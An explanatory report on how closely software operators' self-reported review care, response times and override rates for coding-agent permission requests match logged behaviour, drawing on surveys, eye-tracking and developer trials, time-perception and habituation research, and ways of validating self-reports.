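*Let the Agent Do It?* reports interviews with 18 software practitioners, held between June and August 2026, and a later survey of 115 others, 107 of whom answered questions about permissions. The participants and the requests they were asked about are relevant here, but the study had no logs to compare with their answers.

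| What respondents said about permission requests | Share | People |
|---|---|---|
| I pay close attention to permissions | 70.1% | 75 |
| I read requests carefully | 47.7% | 51 |
| I skim requests | 33.6% | 36 |
| I have become less careful over time | 33.6% | 36 |
| I approve by default | 20.6% | 22 |

The statements are paraphrases, and the numbers of people are calculated from the percentages. The numbers who read, skim and approve by default add up to 109, so at least one respondent chose more than one of these answers. The same person can read a deletion request carefully and approve a test run by default. In the same survey, 76.6 percent said they check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully than other requests.

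People's answers seem to depend a good deal on how the question is worded. At least 24 people said that they pay close attention to permissions but did not say that they read requests carefully. Some of them may look only at the part they consider important; 31.8 percent of respondents said they check the file that a request names. Others may have agreed with the statement about attention because it sounds responsible. A manager who asked only about attention would get a more reassuring answer than one who asked about reading.

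In Claude Code's logs, users approved 93 percent of permission prompts by Anthropic's earlier count and 97 percent by its later one. The contrast with the survey's 47.7 percent is a reason to suspect that some people read less than they say, but it doesn't show that they do. The survey and the logs cover different people, and even careful readers may approve nearly everything if the agent rarely proposes anything harmful. If respondents had agreed to share their logs, the comparison could have provided evidence, particularly if those who said they read carefully turned out to answer long commands in two seconds.

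The researchers acknowledge that they relied on self-reports, and suggest that the share of people who have become less careful is therefore probably an underestimate. This is plausible, since few people like to admit to carelessness, but without logs it remains a guess. The researchers recruited through their own contacts and social media, and note that people with strong opinions about permissions may have been more likely to take part.

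Remarks in an interview are even less suited to comparison with logs, and a researcher who wants an estimate has to ask for one. One participant who complained of having to click something "every 10 seconds" was describing an annoyance. Taken literally, the remark means 360 requests an hour, which a log would almost certainly contradict.

People's opinions of an AI system also can't stand in for estimates of how often they override it. In one experiment in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants rated an unhelpful assistant at only 2.5 out of 7 for reliability, yet followed its advice in 61 percent of the final trials. An employer who knew only that staff distrusted the system might expect them to override it most of the time. Nobody asked the participants how often they had followed the advice, so they may have known the rate accurately.

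### Reported criteria and measured gaze

In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) compared what code reviewers said with where they looked. They asked 32 practitioners from 20 organisations to review four Python files while an eye tracker recorded their gaze. In two of the files, a comment labelled certain passages as AI-generated and gave the prompt that had supposedly produced them, though people had written all the code. Each passage carried the label for some participants and not for others, so differences in the code could not explain the label's effect.

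Participants looked longer at passages with the label. The difference was about 15 seconds, or 60 percent, for one 25-line passage, but negligible for short and simple passages. The length of the jumps their eyes made between the points where they rested did not change. Khojah and colleagues use this length to measure thoroughness, since short jumps suggest line-by-line reading and long ones suggest skimming.

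In interviews afterwards, 20 of the 32 reviewers said they had applied the same approach and criteria to all the code. Khojah and colleagues see a gap between what these reviewers intended and what they did. But a reviewer can look for the same kinds of mistake in two passages and need longer for one of them, so a difference in gaze time does not by itself show that the criteria differed. The label also gave reviewers the prompt to compare the code with, and 14 of the 32 said they had used it in their review.

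The extra gaze time is also an average over all the participants. If the 12 people who said they had changed their criteria looked at a passage for about 13 seconds longer and the other 20 didn't look longer at all, the average increase would still be five seconds. Each participant saw passages with and without the label, so an analysis could test whether the increase was smaller among the 20. Khojah and colleagues don't report that comparison, but they found no consistent gaze pattern that separated the two groups, and they observed that even people who reported no change tended to glance at the label or the code it marked. Some of the 20 were therefore probably unaware of a small shift in attention, which is not enough to say that their accounts contradict the gaze data.

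Many participants also said that they reviewed the labelled code more thoroughly, although their eye movements were no shorter. These can both be true, because someone who reads every line twice looks for longer than someone who reads it once but makes eye movements of the same length. If that is what these participants did, their account was correct and the length of their eye movements didn't reflect it. The experiment didn't score how many faults people found, so it can't show whether the extra time helped. If the researchers had asked participants how many more seconds they spent on the labelled code, they could have compared the answers with the eye tracker's records directly.

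### Confidence and missed defects

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a paired comparison because it includes ratings, activity logs and results from the same people for the same tasks. Each of 36 participants completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it failed a set of automatic checks, and in two it passed the checks but contained a hidden defect. The instructions warned participants that the checks covered only basic functions. After each task, participants rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were in the solution and how thoroughly they had checked the agent's work.

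In the 71 tasks with a hidden defect and usable results, participants fixed 28 of the defects and left 43 in the code. In 34 of those 43 cases, or 79 percent, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5. Confidence was almost as high after failures (an average of 4.12 in the first round of tasks) as after successes (4.30), so a manager could not have used it to pick out the faulty work.

Most participants who left a defect in the code had made some effort to check it. The numbers that Dissanayake and colleagues give for each stage account for all 43 failures:

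| How far the participant got | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required checks | 6 |
| Made general checks, such as rerunning the example | 23 |
| Tested for a specific problem, but not the actual one | 5 |
| Got a result that revealed the defect, but didn't recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect, but didn't fix it | 4 |

One task was to calculate a club member's bill, and the agent's code ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge would not necessarily expose this. A participant had to try something like a charge followed by an equal refund, which should leave a balance of zero. Someone who tested only the cancelled charge could truthfully say that she had checked the code and still have missed the defect. A questionnaire that asks only whether people checked would therefore not show whether their tests could have found it.

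Ratings of thoroughness were more informative than ratings of confidence, but only when the researchers compared the same person's ratings across tasks. Participants rated themselves more thorough on tasks where they spent longer than usual (a correlation of 0.26) or ran the code more often than usual (0.16). The sixteen people who fixed only one of the two hidden defects rated their thoroughness an average of 0.93 points higher on the task where they succeeded.

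Comparisons between people showed no reliable relationship between how they rated themselves and how much they checked. Someone who typically gave herself a 4 had not necessarily checked more than someone who typically gave herself a 3, perhaps because the two used the scale differently. With only 36 people, a weak relationship could have gone unnoticed. If the result holds for approvals, an organisation could ask an operator on which days she was less careful than usual, but shouldn't use such ratings to rank its staff.

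Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks in which they dealt with the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on the others. Part of this difference must be time spent on the repair itself, since a person who doesn't notice a defect has nothing to fix. The times therefore don't show that five more minutes of checking would have been enough.

Between the two rounds, participants saw how their first three solutions had done. The share of hidden defects they fixed then rose from 28 to 51 percent, while their average confidence on those tasks barely changed, from 4.17 to 4.09. Dissanayake and colleagues found no evidence that the feedback had made confidence a better predictor of success. But participants' confidence was less misplaced in the second round because their work had improved. The size of that change can't be calculated, because a rating of 4 out of 5 doesn't correspond to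 any particular probability of being right.

The tasks were short, and some participants said that little was at stake. The defects varied in difficulty, with success rates from 8 to 75 percent, so a different selection would have changed the number of confident failures. No participant estimated a response time or an override rate. The study shows that people can be sure of work they have checked badly, which is a different error from misremembering how long the check took.

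### Estimates of time saved and time spent

Developers misjudged how long their own work took in a trial that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, published in July 2025. Sixteen experienced developers worked on 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI tools. The developers expected the tools to cut their working time by 24 percent, and afterwards they believed the tools had cut it by 20 percent. Tasks actually took 19 percent longer when they could use AI tools, with a 95 percent interval from 2 to 39 percent. *Let the Agent Do It?* cites the trial as an example of a perceived productivity gain alongside a real slowdown.

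For a task that takes 100 minutes without AI, the developers' belief implies 80 minutes with it, and the measured effect implies 119. Their estimate of the relative time was therefore about a third too low, and they mistook a slowdown for a speedup. But to judge how much time a tool saves, a developer has to imagine how long the same task would have taken without it, and she might get this wrong even if she knows exactly how long she worked. An operator who estimates her response time only has to remember what happened.

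The measured times were largely self-reports. Developers stated how long each task had taken once they finished it, and METR had screen recordings to check them against. The trial therefore compares developers' reports on individual tasks with their overall judgement of AI's effect. This suggests that questionnaires may be more reliable when they ask about a single recent event than when they ask for a general impression.

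METR published a follow-up in February 2026, in which developers used newer tools. Developers who had also taken part in the first trial took an estimated 18 percent less time on tasks with AI, with an interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more. For new participants the estimate was 4 percent less, with an interval from 15 percent less to 9 percent more. METR considered these results unreliable because many developers had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. Those were probably tasks where AI helps most, so the real saving may have been larger.

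The follow-up changes the conclusions to draw from the first trial about AI's usefulness more than those about self-reports. If the returning developers still believed that AI saved them 20 percent of their time, they would now be close to the measured figure without having become any better at judging it. An estimate can become accurate because the facts changed, so one accurate estimate is weak evidence that a person estimates well.

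Hospitals could compare clinicians' estimates of how long they spend on patient records with audit logs, which list each action taken in the record system. Here, too, the definition of time can create an apparent error. Suppose a doctor says she spent two hours on records and the log shows 80 minutes. Her estimate seems 50 percent too high. But if the log stops counting after a while without clicks, it may have left out 40 minutes she spent reading letters on the screen.

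A log of reviews would have the same problem. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants who fixed a hidden defect spent 62 percent of their time not typing, compared with 43 percent for those who didn't fix it. People may well be reading and thinking during these pauses. A measure of active time that excludes pauses, as Claude Code's excludes idle periods, could make the most careful operators seem to overestimate how long they worked.

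The broadest comparison of self-reports with logs is a 2021 meta-analysis, or statistical summary of earlier studies, by Douglas Parry and colleagues. It drew on 106 results about phone, computer and social media use, and found a correlation of 0.38 between the use people reported and the use their devices logged. Self-reports were rarely accurate. People overestimated their use in some studies and underestimated it in others, with no statistically reliable direction overall, so researchers can't correct such reports by adding or subtracting a fixed percentage.

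A correlation of 0.38 means that differences in what people report account for about 14 percent of the variation in what they do. If both quantities follow bell curves, then of two people chosen at random, the one who reports more use actually uses the device more about 62 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The pooled correlation doesn't measure how far an individual's report is from the record, which would require limits of agreement.

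It is not known whether operators' estimates are better or worse than people's estimates of their own phone use. Phone use is a familiar activity that adds up to hours, and many phones show their owners the total. Operators would have to recall hundreds of decisions that lasted a few seconds each, usually without ever having seen a figure for them. If their estimates were no better than phone users', asking operators who responds fastest would be only slightly more useful than choosing someone at random.

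## Why people misjudge their own response times and overrides

An operator can estimate her usual response time only if she has some sense of how long individual requests took, and her override rate only if she can remember or work out how often she said no. Psychologists have studied both judgements for decades, mostly with tasks unrelated to AI, and their experiments suggest where an operator's estimates are likely to go wrong.

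### Judging time in advance and afterwards

People estimate durations differently when they know beforehand that they will be asked. In these *prospective* judgements, time spent on a harder task seems shorter. The usual explanation is that tracking time and doing the task compete for attention, so people register less of the passing time when the task is harder. In *retrospective* judgements, the question comes as a surprise, so people work out the duration from what they remember. A demanding period may leave more to remember and so seem longer.

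Block, Hancock and Zakay (2010), in *How cognitive load affects duration judgments*, combined 117 experiments and found that mental load shortened prospective judgements, where people know beforehand that they will be asked to estimate the time, by 0.46 standard deviations. It lengthened retrospective judgements, where they don't know, by 0.26. In prospective experiments that varied task difficulty, people judged easy periods to last 90 percent of their true length and difficult ones 78 percent. If the same ratios applied to a 40-second review, an operator who expected the question would estimate 36 seconds for an easy command and 31 for a difficult one.

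These effects probably matter little for a weekly questionnaire. In the retrospective experiments, load made no difference to periods shorter than a minute, and most reviews of a single command are probably shorter than that. Load made a large difference when interruptions or similar events broke up the period, so an operator might overestimate a long code review with several phone calls in the middle. In the prospective experiments, the effect of load disappeared when people answered many seconds to several minutes later, and an operator who answers on Friday about Tuesday's requests has waited much longer. The finding about delay comes from only seven results, however.

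A large online experiment also casts doubt on the idea that load has opposite effects on the two kinds of judgement. In *Cognitive effects on experienced duration and speed of time* (Nicolaï, Chaumon and van Wassenhove, 2024), participants saw a series of letters for 45 or 90 seconds and said whether each letter matched the previous one or, in the harder version, the one three places back. They then estimated how long the series had lasted. They didn't expect this question the first time, but they did from then on. The experiment collected 994 surprise estimates and more than 14,000 expected ones, and load did not shift the two in opposite directions.

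The experiment doesn't settle the matter. Participants worked at home, most of them during the first Covid-19 lockdown, and the researchers excluded almost a quarter of the surprise estimates, mainly because people did badly at the letter task. An earlier experiment with a similar task, *The effect of attention and working memory*, found that prospective estimates became shorter as load increased. The evidence for the retrospective effect is weaker. Block and colleagues give a 95 percent interval of 0.03 to 0.49 for that effect, so its true size could be close to zero.

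People also tend to give longer time estimates when they know beforehand that they will be asked. *An Ecological Approach to Prospective and Retrospective Timing of Long Durations*, a study of people playing video games, found that these prospective estimates were on average 23 percent higher than retrospective ones, which people gave without warning. An earlier meta-analysis had put the difference at 16 percent. If an organisation warns one team that it will ask about response times but doesn't warn another, the first team may report longer times even if both work at the same pace.

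### Waiting that the operator doesn't notice

An operator who was at lunch while a request waited forty minutes in the queue can only infer the delay, for example from a time shown on the screen. Laboratory experiments suggest that people can also miss a delay when they are sitting in front of whatever is waiting for their response.

Corallo, Sackur and colleagues (2008), in *Limits on introspection*, asked people to estimate their response time after every trial of a simple task. The estimates followed the real times closely when people had only one task. When a second task overlapped with the first, people responded to it more slowly because they were still busy with the first, but their estimates included none of this delay. *Mapping introspection's blind spot* similarly reports that people were largely unaware that the second task was delayed while they finished the first.

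*Subjective estimates of total processing time in dual-tasking* (Bratzke and Bryce, 2022) reports an experiment in which 16 people heard a tone, saw a symbol shortly afterwards and pressed a key in response to each. They responded to the symbol about a quarter of a second more slowly when it appeared 0.05 seconds after the tone than when it appeared 1.25 seconds after. But they thought they had responded faster after the short gap, estimating an average of 0.56 seconds, compared with 0.68 after the long one. They were much better at estimating the total time from the tone to the last key press. Those estimates had an average correlation of 0.70 with the real times, compared with 0.24 for their estimates of the response to the symbol.

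If this carries over to approvals, an operator who finishes an email while a request is on her screen will start timing her response only when she turns to the request. So she will underestimate her response time, even if she judges her review time well.

Several experiments have found this blind spot, but it has limits. In *The surprising role of stimulus modality in the dual-task introspective blind spot*, people missed the delay when a sound came before an image but noticed it when the image came first. *Timing of internal processes* points out that people do notice the time they lose switching between tasks that don't overlap. The delays in these experiments also lasted only fractions of a second, whereas an operator has many clues that forty minutes have passed. The experiments are therefore a reason to distrust an operator's feeling that she responded at once, but they don't show how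 badly she would misjudge a wait of several minutes.

### Counting remembered cases or applying a rate

Conrad, Brown and Cashman (1998) describe two common ways people answer survey questions such as "How many times did you do this last month?" People may recall each occasion and count them, or they may start from a rate, such as once a week, and estimate four times. They tend to count when there are few occasions to remember and to use a rate when there are many.

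An operator who rejected 6 of 200 requests in five days would probably count the rejections she remembers and estimate her approvals from a typical day. Suppose she remembers eight rejections, because two from the previous week still seem recent. She approves about 20 requests on a typical day, so she estimates 100 approvals over the five days. She did approve 20 on each of four days, but on Wednesday the agent made many more requests and she approved 114, so the true total is 194. Her estimates imply an override rate of 8 in 108, or 7.4 percent, while the logged rate is 3 percent.

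People can overestimate how often they override an AI system because rejections are easier to remember than acceptances. When operators reject an output, they have to stop, work out what was wrong and perhaps explain it to a colleague. People tend to think events are more frequent when examples come to mind easily, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman called the availability heuristic in 1973. But people can also undercount. Those who find it hard to recall every case often stop early and add a few for the ones they've missed, usually too few. An operator who made forty rejections might therefore report only twenty-five.

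The opposite should happen with medication alerts, where prescribers may override nine out of ten. Overriding is routine for them and accepting an alert is memorable, so they should underestimate their override rate. If prescribers and supervisors of coding agents both overestimated their overrides, memorability could not be the main cause. The two ways of counting are well established, but their effect on estimates of override rates is still a prediction.

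### How habituation affects memory

Repeated exposure to the same kind of message weakens people's attention to it. In *Tuning out security warnings* (2018), Vance, Jenkins and colleagues measured this habituation with brain scans and eye tracking, then ran a three-week field experiment with permission warnings. People became much less likely to heed the warnings as the experiment went on. The decline was substantially slower for people whose warnings kept changing in appearance, and they still heeded most of them at the end. Repetition itself therefore seems to explain part of the decline, because a new appearance should have made little difference if people had only learned that the warnings were unimportant.

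Habituation could distort estimates because people remember little of what they do without much attention. Someone who locks the same front door every day may not remember whether they locked it this morning. Similarly, an operator will find it hard to distinguish her fiftieth approval of a test run from the previous forty-nine. When asked on a questionnaire how long she spends on such requests, she may rely on her general idea of how she works, which could date from her first weeks, when she read every command.

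If this explanation is right, operators should overestimate the time they spend on routine requests. The error should be larger for common commands than for rare ones, and it should grow with experience. An organisation could check this by asking operators about each type of command separately.

Operators may not notice that they have become habituated. According to *The Fog of Warnings*, which reports three experiments, habituation to ordinary notifications can spread unconsciously to security warnings, even in people who know the difference between the two. An operator could therefore truthfully say that she can tell a test run from a database deletion, and still approve both with the same quick click. Some people do notice a change, however. A third of the respondents in *Let the Agent Do It?* said they had become less careful over time. There is strong evidence that repetition weakens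 attention. It is plausible that weaker attention also makes people's estimates less accurate, but this needs testing with operators.

### Reasons to report careful review

An operator whose job is to check an agent's work has a reason to say she checks it carefully, whatever she remembers. Researchers call such answers *socially desirable*. Frauke Kreuter, Stanley Presser and Roger Tourangeau tested for them in a 2008 study of American university graduates, whose answers they could compare with university records. Graduates were more willing to report embarrassing facts, such as poor grades, in a web questionnaire than to a telephone interviewer. The researchers assigned people to the two methods at random, so differences in memory can't easily explain the result.

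The direction of the error depends on what the operator thinks will make a good impression. She has reason to overstate her review time and the number of requests she rejected if her employer values careful checking, and to understate her response time if it values speed. A doctor may prefer to report few overrides of medication alerts, because ignoring a warning can sound reckless. People have less reason to misreport if they know that someone will compare their answers with a log.

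An organisation can separate the wish to look good from honest mistakes by asking for names on a random half of the questionnaires and using codes on the rest. Memory should be equally good in both groups, so if the named answers are more flattering, people are probably adjusting them. The difference would be a minimum estimate of that adjustment, because some operators may not trust the codes. It would also miss operators who sincerely believe they are more careful than they are.

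### When the question and the log measure different things

These explanations all assume that the operator is wrong, but sometimes she and the log are both right. Suppose she deals with five requests in a day:

| Waited before she looked | Time she spent reading | Response latency | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 s | 10 s | 12 s | Approved |
| 5 s | 20 s | 25 s | Approved after she changed a file path |
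| 90 s | 15 s | 105 s | Approved |
| 600 s | 30 s | 630 s | Rejected |
| 2,400 s | 40 s | 2,440 s | Approved |

In the evening, she says that she usually takes about twenty seconds and that she overruled the agent twice. The log has a median latency of 105 seconds and one rejection. But the median time she spent reading is exactly twenty seconds, and she reasonably counted the changed file path as an override.

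The simplest way to check whether an operator misjudged her response times and overrides is to ask her again with both terms defined. If the log includes when she opened each request and any edits she made, the analyst can also recalculate the figures to match what she meant. If the difference between her estimates and the logged figures disappears, she didn't misjudge anything. It also helps to ask how long each request had been waiting. An operator who answers "since I left for lunch" knew about the delay and left it out of her estimate because she thought the question was about how long she spent reading.

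*Time-on-task estimation for tasks lasting hours spread over multiple days* (Hart, Warren and Edwards, 2025) compared 33 programming students' estimates of their homework time with keystroke logs. Students overestimated the time for 78 percent of their assignments, with a median of 1.45 reported hours for every logged hour. However, the logged time depends on how the researchers treated pauses. Their model counts every pause of less than 45 seconds as work and every pause of more than two hours as a break. For pauses in between, it uses a probability, which is about 37 percent for a ten-minute pause.

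Hart and colleagues think the students probably didn't subtract short breaks, such as looking at their phones. If the students understood the question to exclude breaks, they overestimated their time, but some may have meant the whole time they sat at the desk. Earlier researchers used fixed limits on pauses, ranging from five minutes to an hour, so the same student could look accurate in one study and inaccurate in another. Most of the students believed they could estimate their time accurately.

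Different definitions of response time can't explain every error. Bratzke and Bryce told participants exactly which moments marked the start and end of the time they were estimating, and participants still left out the delay.

### Good uses of self-reports

Operators can provide some information that logs lack. A log shows that an operator rejected a command, but not whether she thought it was dangerous, unnecessary or badly timed. It also can't show whether she meant "always allow" to apply to one project or to all of them. Anthropic had a language model sort users' reasons for interrupting Claude Code, and could have checked the results by asking some of those users.

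Self-reports can also help show whether the operator understood a request. An operator who is asked whether she understood the command is likely to say yes, so it is better to ask her to explain what the command would change and compare her answer with what it actually does.

Even sincere explanations can be wrong. In 1977, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described a study in which shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and tended to prefer the pair on the far right. None of them mentioned its position when asked why. An operator may also give a sensible reason that had nothing to do with her decision. Specific reasons are easier to check. For example, if she says she rejected a command because it named the live database, a researcher can see whether that name was on her screen.

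#### Shorter recall periods

An operator asked at the end of each day instead of each week has fewer rejections to remember, so she is more likely to count them than to guess. She is also less likely to include rejections from the previous week by mistake. But an operator who rejects six requests a week may have days with none, so it takes several days of answers to learn much about her. Asking about shorter periods also doesn't help with a wait she never noticed.

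#### Questions at the moment of decision

Another option is to ask a short question right after a small random sample of decisions, perhaps one in fifty. This takes little recall, and routine approvals are as likely to be sampled as memorable rejections. But operators who expect a question may pay more attention to the time or read more carefully. They may also get used to the questions and click through them. To see whether behaviour has changed, the organisation can compare logged response times from before and after the questions began.

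The order of the questions also affects people's estimates. In Bratzke and Bryce's experiment, people who spent the first half of the session estimating total times later gave longer estimates for single responses when the total was longer, although their actual responses were not slower. A team that asks people to estimate both response latency and review time should therefore vary which it asks about first.

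#### Replaying the session

A researcher can also play back a recording of the session and ask the operator what she noticed and why she made each decision. The recording reminds her of approvals she would otherwise have forgotten. Bratzke and Bryce report from earlier work that people reconstruct the timing of events much better when they mark all the events on one timeline than when they estimate each response time separately. The researcher could ask the operator to mark when the request appeared, when she noticed it and when she decided. She should do this before the playback, because the recording would show her how long she took.

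Replaying a recording to the operator takes more time than a questionnaire and raises greater privacy concerns, since the recording may include private messages. The operator may also invent a plausible reason while watching instead of remembering the real one. Replay is therefore best suited to a few important decisions, which a team can select from the log. For example, the team could replay each approval of a database change that took less than three seconds, preferably on the same day. It could also include some slower approvals, so that operators don't feel accused when they are invited to a replay.
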